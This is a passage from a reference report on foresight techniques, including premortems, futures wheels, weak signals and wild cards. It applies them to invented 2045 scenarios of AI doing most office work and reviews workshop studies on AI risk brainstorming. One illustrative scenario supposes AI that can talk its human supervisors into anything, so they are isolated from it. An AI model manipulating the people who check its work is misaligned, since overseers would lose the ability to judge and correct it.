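These reasons are useful, and each suggests a repair. The government could tax sales where the customers live, treat firms with the same owner as one firm, link the benefit to housing costs and write the formula into law. These changes improve the plan a lot, but they leave the world around it the same. It still has firms, ministers and offices, and people still supervise AI three days a week.

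A premortem directs people's attention to the plan, so they will mostly change the surrounding world only as much as they need to make the plan fail. An official asked to explain why a tax failed could write that firms had ceased to exist by 2045, but tax avoidance would explain the failure well enough.

The following adaptation is this reference's own, and none of the experiments above tested it. The group works on the scenario itself, and the leader makes a different announcement: "It is 2045. Somebody has found this scenario in an archive, and everyone who reads it thinks it is quaint. Why?" The other steps stay the same, except that at the end the group revises the scenario. Some possible answers, all invented:

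- People supervised the AI. Insurers found in the 2030s that human corrections caused more mistakes than they prevented, and stopped covering work that a person had changed.
- There were firms. AI systems now set up a business for a single contract and close it the same afternoon.
- The government taxed firms once a year, which is longer than most businesses now last.
- Only the office had changed. People now expect to live to 110, and the scenario doesn't mention it.
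- AI did office work at all. After a series of frauds, courts stopped accepting documents without a human author, and firms hired their clerks back.

The last answer matters because a scenario can also look quaint when it predicts too much change, as the RAND expert's prediction of working apes does today. Most people will take "quaint" to mean that change came faster than the scenario predicted, so the leader should ask for at least one answer in which it came more slowly.

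A revised scenario might use the first three answers:

> In 2045, a typical business lasts an afternoon. AI systems set it up, use it to carry out one contract, and close it. No insurer covers work that a person has changed. The government immediately takes a share of every payment and uses it to give everyone an income.

This differs much more from the baseline image than the repaired tax plan does. The adapted question requires people to find fault with the world in the scenario, and they can't answer it by saying that firms will probably still exist. It also gives them some of what Inayatullah calls distance, because they must look at the habits of the 2020s as outsiders. If people imagine the future through typical examples, as *Prototypical prospection* suggests, many first answers will still be borrowed from films. Asking which sentence looked odd first, and in what year, should make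 it harder to reply with a general remark about robots.

Pretending to be certain is also riskier here than in Klein's version. If a sound plan goes through a premortem, the team loses an hour and perhaps adds some safeguards it didn't need. If the baseline image is roughly right, a group that accepts the leader's announcement will replace it with something worse. Keeping both scenarios and treating the answers as questions to investigate would be safer. For example, insurers already have to decide what to charge firms that use AI. If they begin to charge less when no person reviews the work, the baseline image of human supervisors will look doubtful long before 2045.

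## Futures wheels and the consequences of consequences

A futures wheel works forwards from a change to its consequences, then to the consequences of those consequences, whereas a premortem works back from an outcome to its causes. Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971 as a graduate student in education. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) calls it a kind of structured brainstorming that needs only paper, a pen and "one or more fertile minds". It is still in official use. *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, a guide from the United Nations Development Programme, has planning teams draw a wheel for each of the outcomes they consider most important.

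The baseline image includes people supervising AI and the government paying a benefit, but not what follows from either. A higher-order consequence is two or more steps from the original change. In *The Futures Wheel*, a research note for managers of forests and other natural resources, Bengston (2015) argues that most analyses stop at the obvious direct effects, although later ones may matter more.

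### How a wheel grows

The leader writes the change in the middle of a large sheet and asks, "If this occurs, what happens next?" Each answer goes at the end of a spoke, and these answers form the first ring. The leader then asks the same question about every item in the first ring to form the second, and about every item in the second to form the third. The group finishes each ring before starting the next, since Bengston warns that following one chain to its end produces linear thinking and poorer ideas. Bengston usually stops at the third ring because anything further out is too tenuous.

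One of Bengston's examples began with forests across the northern United States all growing old at the same time. The group found five first-order consequences, 26 second-order ones and 122 third-order ones. The third-order consequences included more political influence over forest management and a loss of tourists who come to watch wildlife, neither an obvious result of aging forests.

In Glenn's version of the futures wheel, the leader tells the group to forget the change at the centre when it works on the second ring. This keeps people from repeating their first answers, but it also lets them assume that the rest of the world is as it is today. Suppose the change is that AI does most office work, and a first-order consequence is that bank clerks lose their jobs. Someone who has forgotten the change may answer that the clerks retrain as bookkeepers, even though AI would be doing that work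 too. Forgetting the change hardly matters when it is small, because the rest of the world does stay much the same, but for advanced AI the leader should probably ask people to remember it.

Glenn was dissatisfied with the original futures wheel because it didn't always produce a broad enough range of consequences. Economists, for instance, tended to name economic ones. A second version therefore divides the wheel into areas chosen in advance, such as politics, culture, education and the environment, and requires consequences in each. Trainers have used this version since the late 1970s, though much less than the original. It suits the baseline image well because that image covers little besides work and tax.

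### One branch from the baseline image

Suppose the change at the centre is "AI does most office work". One complete branch, with three consequences at each step and every item made up, might look like this:

- A degree no longer leads to an office job.
  - Fewer people go to university.
    - Some university towns lose their largest employer.
    - People have their first child in their early twenties.
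    - Universities fill their empty places with retired people.
  - Schools stop preparing children for competitive exams.
    - Children spend most of the school day on sport, music and practical skills.
    - Parents have no exam results to compare schools by.
    - The few remaining employers set tests of their own.
  - Parents can no longer use education to give their children an advantage.
    - They buy their children shares in AI companies instead.
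    - Wealthy families take a close interest in whom their children marry.
    - Inheritance tax decides elections.

The group could turn part of this branch into a scenario:

> In 2045 AI does most office work and few people go to university. Many people have their first child at 22. Education no longer gives anyone an advantage, so wealthy parents take a close interest in whom their children marry, and inheritance tax is the issue that decides elections.

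This effect is on content, mainly its depth. The group started with a sentence about offices and reached childbirth and marriage without having to find a metaphor or agree on an end state. Some of this future is familiar from Jane Austen's novels, where people's comfort depends on inheritance and marriage, but it is still very different from three days a week at the firm.

However, adding more rings to the wheel will not lead a group to question the assumptions at its centre, such as that people in 2045 will still need contracts, reports and invoices, or that "office work" is a sensible way to describe what AI does. Causal layered analysis at least directs people to such assumptions.

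### The rule of unanimity

In Glenn's basic version, people add consequences quickly with little or no evaluation, then edit the wheel to make it more "realistic". Glenn also describes a slower alternative, which Peter Wagschal called the "rule of unanimity", where the group discusses each consequence and adds it only if everyone finds it plausible. Wagschal argued that wheels lead to unexpected consequences so quickly that, without some restriction, groups would reach conclusions too speculative to be of much use.

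The rule is much harsher on unfamiliar ideas than it sounds. Suppose each of a group's six members has a 95% chance of finding a familiar consequence plausible and a 60% chance of finding an unfamiliar one plausible. If they judge independently, all six will accept the familiar consequence 74% of the time (0.95⁶) and the unfamiliar one less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶). If four votes out of six were enough, the unfamiliar one would be accepted 54% of the time. Members of real groups talk to each other, so their judgements aren't independent, but any one member can still keep an idea out.

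In the branch above, everyone would probably accept that universities might recruit retired people, which some already do, but somebody would object to the marriages. The rule also does more damage near the centre of the wheel. If one person can't believe that degrees will lose their value, the group loses that consequence and the twelve that would have followed from it.

Bengston tells facilitators to do the opposite, keeping discussion to a minimum and admitting possibilities "however remote". In some versions of the method, participants score each consequence for likelihood and desirability once the wheel is complete. Scoring at the end addresses most of Wagschal's worry, because the group can set aside low-scoring consequences after everyone has had the chance to build on them.

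### The arithmetic of long chains

A wheel with three consequences for every item holds a manageable 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 consequences by the third ring. But Bengston expects about five for every item, and 15 to 20 or more in the first ring if the change is broad. At five per item, 20 first-order consequences would lead to 100 second-order and 500 third-order ones, and few groups would have the patience to write them all down. Bengston therefore finds that the wheel works best on relatively narrow, well-defined changes.

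AI that does most office work is a broad change to put at the centre of a futures wheel. A group could get a tidier wheel by choosing a smaller change, such as AI drafting all contracts, but a smaller change leaves more of today's world in place. A group that wants an unfamiliar future may therefore have to accept an untidy wheel.

A long chain of consequences can also be improbable even when each step is likely. Suppose each consequence has a probability of 0.7 once everything before it in the chain has happened. A third-order consequence then has a probability of 0.7³, or 0.343, of coming about through that chain. Its total probability may be higher, because it could happen for other reasons (cheaper housing might also lead people to have children earlier). The 0.343 figure applies only if the event at the centre of the wheel happens. If the chance that AI does most office work by 2045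 is itself 0.7, the chance of reaching the end of the chain is about 0.24.

Across the whole wheel, however, about 16 of the 39 consequences would come about along their paths, on average, using the same made-up figures. If the links are also independent, the chance that at least one of the 27 third-order consequences comes about is roughly 97%. A planner therefore has good reason to expect some higher-order consequences, but little idea which ones.

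The scenario with the early children and the watchful parents depends on six links, so its probability is only about 12%, the same as for a six-step backcast, even if the event at the centre of the wheel is certain.

### What the rings leave out

The rings of a futures wheel show how many steps separate a consequence from the original change, but not how many years. Glenn acknowledges that the wheel can obscure both the timing of consequences and their relative probability. In the branch above, parents who expect degrees to lose their value might buy shares in AI companies in the 2020s, long before AI does most office work. A third-order consequence would then come before the change that supposedly produced it, because people act on what they expect.

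The wheel also handles feedback poorly. If fewer people go to university, fewer can check what AI produces. Firms may then let AI check its own work, so AI does even more office work and universities lose still more students. A group may well notice such a loop while drawing a wheel, which Glenn considers one of the method's strengths. Glenn gives the example of highways that attract drivers, whose congestion leads to more highways. But the wheel doesn't show how strong a loop is or what would stop it. To answer those questions, Glenn recommends going on to a formal model of the system.

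The branches affect one another too. Whether people have children at 22 depends partly on how generous the benefit is, which belongs to a separate branch about taxes. Branches can also contradict each other. A wheel drawn for the US National Security Agency about its growing dependence on software included both "more control" and "less control". Glenn sees this as useful because it shows that managers could react to the same event in different ways, though a scenario writer still has to choose one.

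Drawing every connection between a wheel's branches would produce what Glenn calls "intellectual spaghetti". Bengston suggests following the wheel with a cross-impact analysis, which systematically assesses how the key consequences affect each other. Among 39 consequences there are 39 × 38, or 1,482, possible effects of one on another, so the group would have to choose a handful. Leaving out the connections is a serious gap for scenarios of advanced AI, because wages, firms and taxes are likely to change together and a wheel puts them on separate branches.

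Even the links that a group does draw may not be causal. Glenn originally asked what necessarily goes with a change, because two developments can go together without either causing the other. Most facilitators now ask about consequences, which makes the exercise easier to follow but also makes groups more likely to mistake developments that go together for cause and effect.

### Futures wheels compared with other methods

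Several companies that sell risk-assessment software have built futures wheels into their products, and much of the recent evidence about the technique comes from AI risk assessment. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten evaluation workshops with 54 participants in total. Each team thought of benefits and risks of an AI product, then proposed ways to reduce the risks.

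Six of the teams discussed a companion chatbot that offers emotional support. Two drew futures wheels. Two did empathy mapping, in which they chose a particular person and wrote down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels about the product. The other two brainstormed freely on a blank canvas. For each method, one team could use an AI assistant and one could not. Four more teams discussed a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants, using either futures wheels or empathy mapping, again with and without AI. People recruited online who worked in law or AI engineering then rated every idea.

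Govers and colleagues dropped free-form brainstorming from the kidney workshops because, they write, the chatbot workshops had shown a clear advantage for structured methods. Their appendix doesn't support this for the wheel. It gives these average ratings for risks, with plausibility on a five-point scale and novelty on a three-point scale:

| Where the risk came from | Chatbot: plausibility | Chatbot: novelty | Kidney system: plausibility | Kidney system: novelty |
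|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form brainstorming | 3.72 | 1.79 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wheel, first ring | 3.69 | 1.83 | 3.79 | 1.93 |
| Wheel, second ring | 3.55 | 1.71 | 3.68 | 1.89 |
| Wheel, third ring | 3.32 | 1.80 | 2.72 | 1.84 |
| Empathy mapping | 4.03 | 1.90 | 3.71 | 1.66 |

For the chatbot, the futures wheel produced risks that were about as novel as those from a blank canvas, and no more plausible. Empathy mapping produced risks that were more novel and more plausible. For the kidney system, the wheel's risks were more novel than those from empathy mapping, so neither method was reliably better.

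For both products, raters judged the third ring less plausible than the first but no more novel, and the same was true of the benefits that teams listed. The drop in plausibility is to be expected, since each step in a chain depends on the earlier ones. The lack of added novelty is rather discouraging, because if working outwards led people to unfamiliar ideas, the third ring should have seemed stranger to the raters.

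One possible reason is that long chains converge, since almost any technology can lead in three steps to loneliness, inequality or a loss of trust. The raters also scored how specific each risk was to the product on a three-point scale, and for the chatbot this score fell from 1.91 in the first ring to 1.69 in the third. The marriages in the branch above are unusual partly because each step keeps to one particular subject. A facilitator could encourage this by asking participants to revise any third-order consequence that would fit equally well on a wheel about another technology.

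The instructions may also have contributed. Govers and colleagues describe using the rule of unanimity, and they asked participants to think as developers at the company that made the product and to name risks specific enough for a developer to fix. These instructions suit a product assessment but discourage participants from imagining a different society.

None of these comparisons is strong. Only one team evaluated each combination of product, method and AI help, so even with a large number of ratings, nobody can separate the effect of a method from the talents of the people who used it. The appendix's figures for the chatbot also appear to include earlier workshops in which the researchers were still designing the AI assistant.

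### What AI help added

The study was mainly about the effect of AI help. The three teams with the chatbot produced 242 benefits, risks and mitigations, 48% more than the 163 produced by the three teams without it. Raters also found the assisted teams' ideas more plausible. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, so it seems to have helped people think of more ideas themselves.

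Govers and colleagues write that AI help made no difference to novelty, but their results table shows one small exception. The chatbot's benefits scored significantly higher for novelty with AI help, at 2.02 against 1.90 on the three-point scale, while the risks and mitigations showed no significant difference. A gain of 0.12 on one kind of idea doesn't change the overall result much.

The discrepancy is larger for the kidney system. The increase in ideas is 22% in the text but 41% by the counts in the table, 138 with AI and 98 without. The assisted teams also had more members in total, 14 against 11, so they produced only about 11% more ideas per person.

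The researchers noticed that the risks people thought of were more systemic and longer-term than the AI's, which mostly concerned failures of the product itself. People making a futures wheel need help with those broader consequences, but this result is weak evidence of what AI could now contribute to the outer rings. The prompts asked the AI for specific, actionable risks in under ten words and gave as a good example a system that misjudges job applications from people with foreign names, so the model was unlikely to suggest broad social changes, such as changes to marriage. The workshops also took place in mid-2025 with GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models.

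The participants' preferences may last longer. An early version of the assistant offered ideas unprompted every few minutes, and participants found it intrusive and patronising. They preferred to think of their own ideas first and ask for help when they were stuck. One participant said that under time pressure the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions. In a futures wheel, people are most likely to be tired and short of time when they reach the third ring, where the ideas most need criticism.

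### Changing the starting list

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used AI before the workshop instead of during it. They had language models play people with a stake in a companion chatbot, such as a parent, a regulator or a clinical pharmacist. Each simulated person suggested others who should take part, and the models passed risks to one another through a network. The researchers then prioritized risks from the simulated people who linked otherwise separate groups.

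To see whether the resulting list helped people, they recruited 11 teams of young chatbot users, 40 people in all and mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and randomly assigned each team one of two lists. Five teams read a list of risks that AI practitioners had produced in the chatbot workshops run by Govers and colleagues. Six teams read an equally long list from the network of models. All 11 then drew a futures wheel with three rings. The average number of risks per team was:

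| Ring | Practitioners' list | Network's list |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams' results differed only in the outer rings. Because every team used a wheel, the experiment tests the effect of the starting list and isn't evidence that futures wheels produce higher-order consequences. It can't show what a team would have come up with using a blank sheet, or the same list without rings.

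The result is promising but limited as a test of the list. Zhou and colleagues report no significance test for the difference, and with five teams in one group and six in the other, one or two talkative teams could account for much of it. They counted and categorized the teams' risks but reported no ratings of how novel or plausible those risks were. If the third ring resembled the one in the earlier study, many of the extra risks may have been fairly ordinary.

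The lists differed in how concrete they were as well as in their source. The network's list had many concrete events, for example that users "could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly". The practitioners' list had more abstract items, such as "difficulties in legislating effectively". It is much easier to say what happens after somebody takes medicine incorrectly than what happens after legislating proves difficult. The teams may therefore have gone further because their list described concrete events. If so, any facilitator could get the same benefit by phrasing the first ring as events.

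Some of the extra risks may repeat items from the list. Teams with the network's list named an average of 3.5 risks about failures and limitations of the AI system, while the other teams named none. The network's list contained many such failures, including a chatbot that misses signs of a crisis and one that stops working when too many people use it. Participants in RAND's backcasting workshop also seem to have picked up the themes of the case studies they had read.

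Zhou and colleagues also compared the network's risks directly with those from a single model, and found the network's about 1.1 points more novel on a five-point scale. However, they scored only risks that matched one the practitioners had already listed. This excluded any risk that no practitioner had thought of, which is the kind that people looking for novel risks should most want to find.

Both studies also recorded far fewer consequences than a full wheel would have. If five first-order risks each led to three more, and each of those to another three, a team would have 15 in the second ring and 45 in the third. The teams with the practitioners' list had about five in each ring, or one new consequence for every old one, so their drawings were closer to five separate chains than a wheel. Bengston's forest group produced 122 third-order consequences, so people can do much more than this,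 perhaps with more time or a change that they know well.

### Workshops in six countries

Both 2026 studies are about products that exist or nearly exist. Companion chatbots already had millions of users, so participants could draw on their own experience and didn't need to imagine new institutions. The largest set of AI workshops to use a version of the wheel was broader, but it also began with uses of current technology.

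For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) brought together members of the public in Nigeria (30), Japan (23) and Germany (23) to discuss generative AI in education, public services or the arts. Each group started from a question, such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?", and mapped the consequences in up to four rings. When participants began to have fewer new ideas, the facilitator handed out cards with critical questions about risks and examples of past failures. Participants voted for the consequences most worth discussing and assessed how likely and serious they were. They then agreed on an aim and worked backwards to the measures that would achieve it.

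This is a sensible way to combine a futures wheel with backcasting, because these groups, unlike those in RAND's workshop, chose their own aim, and did so after exploring what might go wrong.

The workshop series later grew to 284 participants in six countries, with some groups discussing facial recognition and related technologies. Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags report in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* that at least 96% of those who discussed generative AI thought it could be part of a desirable future under certain conditions, and 93% wanted legally binding rules. Participants asked for better education, regulation and infrastructure, and for people with expertise in each area to help introduce the systems. These findings are useful for understanding what people want from AI policy, but a well-run consultation without consequence mapping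 might have produced them too. Because every group followed the same basic process, the workshops can't show what the mapping added.

Epp, Moesgen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinventing the Wheel*, are more confident about Future Ripples, a similar adaptation for innovation teams. From their analysis of workshop activities and results, they conclude that it can help teams develop "diverse, novel, yet plausible futures". The ratings from Govers and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, at least for novelty in the outer rings.

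The starting questions may limit these workshops more than the number of rings does. A question about a learning companion becoming standard "in education" presupposes pupils, lessons and qualifications, and adding a fourth ring is unlikely to remove those assumptions. One remedy is to take a strange consequence from the edge of one wheel and put it at the centre of another. A group that began with "What if inheritance mattered more than anything a person could learn?" would start without assuming a classroom.

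## Wild cards, weak signals and deliberately implausible scenarios

A group that wants a strange event at the centre of its futures wheel can draw on weak signals or wild cards. Weak signals are early, ambiguous signs of a change that may become important, and people find them by scanning current developments. Wild cards are events judged improbable that would have large effects, and workshop participants mostly invent them.

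### Weak signals

Igor Ansoff, who wrote about corporate strategy, took up weak signals after the oil crisis of the early 1970s. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms caught unprepared by the crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed the lack of such systems when earlier shocks caught companies unprepared.

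Ansoff later defined weak signals as warnings, events and developments "still too incomplete to permit an accurate estimation of their impact", a definition quoted by Hiltunen (2010), in *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning*. They present firms with a dilemma. A firm that waits for complete information will keep running into crises, but a firm that acts on vague information can't plan in any detail. Ansoff's answer was to match the response to how much the firm knows. Suppose an insurer starts to charge less for accounts that no person has checked, the early sign suggested after the premortem. An accounting firm that hears of this discount might pass through Ansoff's five stages of knowledge:

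1. It senses that something about liability is changing.
2. It learns the source, which is that human corrections now cause more mistakes than they prevent.
3. It can describe the threat: cover for accounts checked by people will become expensive.
4. It has worked out some possible responses.
5. It can forecast what each response would achieve.

At the first stage the firm only watches. Later it might avoid signing a long lease on offices for supervisors, and it makes a full plan only once it knows much more. Hiltunen finds the scheme hard to use because a signal's strength is hard to judge.

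Scanning means searching many sources for such signs. Graham Molitor, another pioneer of the 1970s, believed that changes in public policy build up over years in a fairly regular order: odd events, then commentary by experts and campaigners, specialist publications, organisations, and finally laws in a few pioneering places. A scanner can therefore look for early signs at each stage. When Hiltunen asked futurists around the world about their sources, they valued personal contacts most. This is a slight concern if those contacts are mostly other futurists.

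Ansoff also described three filters that can stop a firm from noticing or acting on a weak signal. The firm's scanning methods limit what it can see, its managers' past experience limits what they take seriously, and powerful managers can block whatever doesn't fit their outlook. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023) write in *Building Hyper-Awareness* that many organisations scan for weak signals but most of them dismiss what they find as anomalies.

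One critic discussed by Hiltunen objects that the theory seems to assume that something out there is sending us messages. A sign means little until somebody interprets it. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018), in *Surprising Scenarios*, give the example of Nancy Kress's novels about people who never sleep. Someone scanning for weak signals could read them as near-satire about how little people sleep, a guess about human evolution, or a complaint about mental overload. Likewise, somebody who already expects the baseline image will probably read the insurer's discount as a pricing experiment.

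### Wild cards

Three organisations in France, Denmark and the US introduced the term "wild card" in 1992, mainly for use in business. John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American research group, extended it to other areas. *Wild Cards* (2001), adapted from his book *Out of the Blue*, defines wild cards as events with low probability and very high impact that directly affect people worldwide, are potentially disruptive, move fast, and are beyond the control of any single institution or person.

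The requirement that a wild card happen quickly excludes the most events. The entry of large numbers of women into paid work in the 1950s was unexpected and greatly affected families and economies, but *Wild Cards* doesn't count it because society had time to adjust. By this standard, AI taking over most office work could be a wild card if it happened in one year, but probably not if it took twenty. A group that collects only wild cards of this kind may therefore imagine today's society going through a series of sudden shocks, and overlook how society itself could gradually change.

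Later authors have loosened the definition. Bengston's *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (2023) sorts wild cards by how easily anyone could detect them in advance. Some are "in plain sight", such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which public health experts had warned about for years. Others are "on the horizon", meaning people might detect them with effort, imagination and luck. The rest are "over the horizon", meaning nobody can. A pandemic that experts consider inevitable is hardly improbable, so "improbable" often describes what most people believe rather than what the evidence supports. Hauptman and Steinmüller allow for this by defining low likelihood as most people currently perceive it.

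Researchers usually generate many wild cards and then ask experts to rate them. In a European transport study that Bengston describes, researchers found wild cards by searching publications about the future, interviewing specialists and brainstorming. Experts then rated 14 wild cards for likelihood, impact, timing and other qualities. iKNOW, a larger EU project that ran from 2008 to 2011, collected more than a thousand wild cards and weak signals, some from science fiction. Its team selected 60 of each for detailed assessment. Experts scored each wild card's impact from 1 to 5 in eight areas, including the economy and security, and judged how well prepared decision makers were for it. They generally found very little preparation, even for the wild cards they considered most important.

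Petersen's own rating scheme, the Arlington Impact Index, has seven factors:

- how soon the event might come
- how widely it would be felt
- how vulnerable people are to it
- how uncertain its outcome is
- how much opposition it would meet
- how quickly it would change things
- how deeply it would affect individual lives

The index doesn't include probability, so a group can't score an event down just for sounding unlikely. But the group also can't use the index to decide which events deserve its time. One of iKNOW's wild cards, for example, is an invisibility spray sold in high-street shops.

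At least one of many unlikely events may well happen, as with the outer ring of a futures wheel. With 60 independent wild cards at 1% each, the chance is 45%. Scenario writers often leave such events out. Bengston cites a review of 22 scenario studies in which only half included any discontinuity, whether gradual or abrupt. All but one of those used intuitive group work, while the studies without discontinuities relied more on experts, data and models. Group work may encourage people to imagine breaks with the past, or people who want to imagine them may prefer group work.

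### Why a useful idea might sound ridiculous

In 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later an American general, wrote a war game about a surprise attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor. According to Bengston, his fellow officers refused to play it because they thought the possibility "so improbable that it did not constitute a proper basis for maneuver". Japan attacked the following year. The officers had rejected the scenario as implausible before anyone could learn from it. Hauptman and Steinmüller think futurists make the same mistake, because "plausible" often means only that an idea fits the images of the future people already share.

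Dator's rule is that useful ideas about the future should appear ridiculous. He reasons that new technologies let people behave in new ways, and new values follow. People who judge such behaviour in advance use values based on older technology, so it seems obscene, impossible or stupid to them. Later it becomes familiar and eventually normal. Dator concludes that the future which people, even professionals, call "most likely" is often among the least likely. But he says futurists have the extra burden of making a ridiculous idea plausible by collecting evidence and working out how it might develop.

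This reason applies to behaviour and values much more than to gadgets. A scenario with talking furniture in every office may sound ridiculous, but it isn't strange in the way Dator predicts if everyone in it still admires hard work and wants a promotion.

The futures researcher Joseph Voros gives ridiculous futures a class of their own. In The Voroscope's *On examining Preposterous! futures*, a blog post from 2015, he draws the future as a widening cone and sorts ideas by how people judge them. The examples here are fictional, and another reader might well place them differently:

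| Class | How people judge it | Example for 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | Business as usual, continued | The baseline image |
| Probable | Likely, usually on current trends | AI does most office work, and firms employ fewer people |
| Plausible | Could happen, as we now understand the world | A public fund provides most household income |
| Possible | Might happen, with knowledge we don't yet have | People join their minds to AI systems |
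| Preposterous | Impossible, or will "never" happen | No country has a government |

Two further classes are preferable futures, which people think ought to happen, and potential futures, which include everything, even what nobody can yet imagine. Voros is most interested in the boundary between possible and preposterous. He argues that when people say something will never happen, the idea usually conflicts with an unstated assumption. The useful response is to identify that assumption and check whether it still holds.

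### Exercises in deliberate weirdness

The best-documented exercise was published with Kokotajlo's list of possible changes before AGI. He and Asya Bergal made a button that generates a random future from the list. The user first gives each change a probability of happening, in a way that matters strategically, before advanced AI arrives. The button then uses these probabilities to select which changes occur. A group without the button can do the same by drawing a random number for each change.

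The button does not account for correlations, so Kokotajlo suggests redoing any future that seems silly and flipping a coin to choose between contradictory results. He also describes a slower version that mostly avoids the problem. The user enters probabilities for the next five years only, draws, records the result as history, revises the probabilities accordingly, and draws again for the following five years.

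Replacing randomly drawn futures that seem silly filters for plausibility again. Kokotajlo once concluded that his probabilities were too high because they produced futures that were too crazy. He may have been right, but modest probabilities can also produce crazy futures. If a list has forty independent changes, each with a 10% chance, a draw contains four of them on average, and only about 1.5% of draws contain none. Someone who finds every draw too crazy has to decide whether the probabilities are wrong or whether a world with four large changes would look crazy anyway.

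*60+ Possible Futures* lists whole outcomes instead of separate changes. In one, a treaty limits the computing power available for AI. In another, an AGI adopts a major religion and devotes itself to theology, and in a third it leaves for a distant galaxy. Readers can propose additions, and the compiler accepts any that don't substantially overlap with existing entries and seem at least 0.01% likely. Sixty entries that only just met that threshold would have a combined probability of 0.6%. The list is meant to help readers make their own probabilities explicit and choose futures to work towards. This report adds another use for it, which is to draw an entry at random and rewrite a scenario to fit it. Every entry has the same chance of being drawn, regardless of how likely the outcome is.

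Three more exercises are also constructions for this reference:

- Delete an institution. Choose one that the scenario takes for granted and write down everything it does. Then remove it, and for each task say who does it now or what happens because nobody does.
- Reverse a constant. Choose a relationship that every draft has kept, such as people checking the work of AI. State the opposite, and explain how people came to accept it.
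- Set a quota for absurdity. Write twelve details of daily life, at least three of which make someone in the group laugh or object. For each of these, write what would have to change for people in 2045 to find it normal, and drop any that nobody can explain.

### The baseline image without a government, and with a random draw

The national government has survived most of the rewritten versions of the baseline image, so it is a good institution to delete. In the original it taxes firms and pays the benefit, and it presumably also enforces contracts and decides who belongs to the country. With those tasks reassigned, a fictional version might read:

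> In 2045 AI does most office work and no country has a government. Everyone belongs to one of about forty mutual societies, wherever they live. A society's AI systems earn its income, pay each member an allowance and settle disputes with other societies. Members may switch societies every January.

A society that pays benefits and settles disputes is largely a government under another name, as somebody in the group will object, but it has no territory. The baseline image assumed that people receive benefits because of where they live, and that the body paying them can tax whatever happens there. Without those assumptions, the group has to consider new questions, such as who mends a road shared by members of nine societies, and whether any society will accept people who are expensive to look after.

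For the random draw, suppose that two of Kokotajlo's changes come up: much stronger tools for persuading people, and technology such as lie detectors that lets people make more credible promises. Another fictional version might then be:

> In 2045 AI does most office work and can talk almost anyone into almost anything, so the people who check its work may not speak to it. They live in closed compounds on six-month contracts and take a lie-detector test every Friday. The government taxes their firms to fund a benefit.

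The baseline image assumed that competent supervisors could judge the work. Here competence isn't enough, because the system can change its supervisors' minds. The same tools would presumably work on voters, so the group also has to ask who persuaded voters to support the tax. The compound combines an oil rig with an isolated jury, so it is less original than it first appears. But the group could explore it without anyone in the group having to believe in it, or even think of it, first.

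### Whether strange futures are more likely to be accurate

If accurate futures usually seem strange, it doesn't follow that strange futures are usually accurate. Suppose a group lists 1,000 details of life in 2045, and 20 of them will come true. Suppose also that 90% of the true details and 80% of the false ones sound ridiculous today. All these figures are made up:

| | Will come true | Won't come true | Share that comes true |
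|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds ridiculous | 18 | 784 | 2.2% |
| Sounds sensible | 2 | 196 | 1.0% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for the ridiculous details:

P(true | ridiculous) = P(ridiculous | true) × P(true) / P(ridiculous) = 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.802 ≈ 0.022

Learning that a detail sounds ridiculous therefore raises its chance of being true from 2% to only 2.2%. Even this small gain depends on the assumption that 80% of false details sound ridiculous. If 95% did, a ridiculous detail would have a 1.9% chance of being true and a sensible one 3.9%, so sounding ridiculous would be evidence against a detail. Dator's rule is about how true ideas sound and doesn't cover how often false ones sound ridiculous, though experiments on how people judge plausibility might help to estimate this.

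The same table supports the complaint about using plausibility as a filter. If the group threw out every ridiculous detail, it would lose 18 of the 20 true ones. Keeping the ridiculous details would save those 18 but also retain 784 false ones, and the group couldn't tell them apart by how strange they are.

Asking people to be strange on purpose probably lowers the share of ridiculous ideas that come true, since false ones are so easy to invent. If the group added 800 more ridiculous details and two of them came true, that share would fall from 2.2% to 1.2%.

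Pearl Harbor is a misleading guide for the same reason. People retell the story of Ridgway's war game because the attack came. They have little reason to remember the times officers rejected a war game about an attack that never happened, but a fair estimate would need to count those too.

### Attention, decoration and hidden assumptions

Strange scenarios also take time to assess. An expert who rated all 60 of iKNOW's selected wild cards in eight areas, for a single country, would give 480 impact scores. Hauptman and Steinmüller concede that a creative team can invent far more wild cards than anyone could prepare for. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* argues that "truly out-there scenarios" should make organisations better at adapting to and recovering from any shock. This is reasonable advice for a power grid operator, since spare parts are useful after many kinds of disaster. It helps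 much less with picturing how people live in 2045, because being able to recover from any shock gives no reason to prefer one picture over another.

Many strange details leave the rest of a scenario unchanged. One of iKNOW's wild cards is an invisibility spray, a remarkable product that people still buy in ordinary shops. Another is a lottery whose winners enjoy a period of luxury and then accept a painless death, to reduce the population. The lottery is much more disturbing, and it changes what people regard as a good citizen, so family life and medicine could hardly stay the same. A group can test a strange detail by replacing it with an ordinary one and checking whether anything else in the scenario has to change.

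Borrowing from science fiction doesn't solve the problem. Hauptman and Steinmüller note that its writers often combine futuristic technology with traditional societies, and that the ideas iKNOW took from science fiction were not very different in quality from those it found elsewhere. Writing fiction can still force people to be specific. In FESTOS, a project on future security threats, one wild card was a remote signal that makes products built with nanotechnology fall apart. A workshop participant mentioned a black market for such products. The writers turned this into a flea market selling older goods that had survived, then had to decide who traded there and how they earned a living. Hauptman and Steinmüller warn that writers can easily add more of this detail than a scenario needs.

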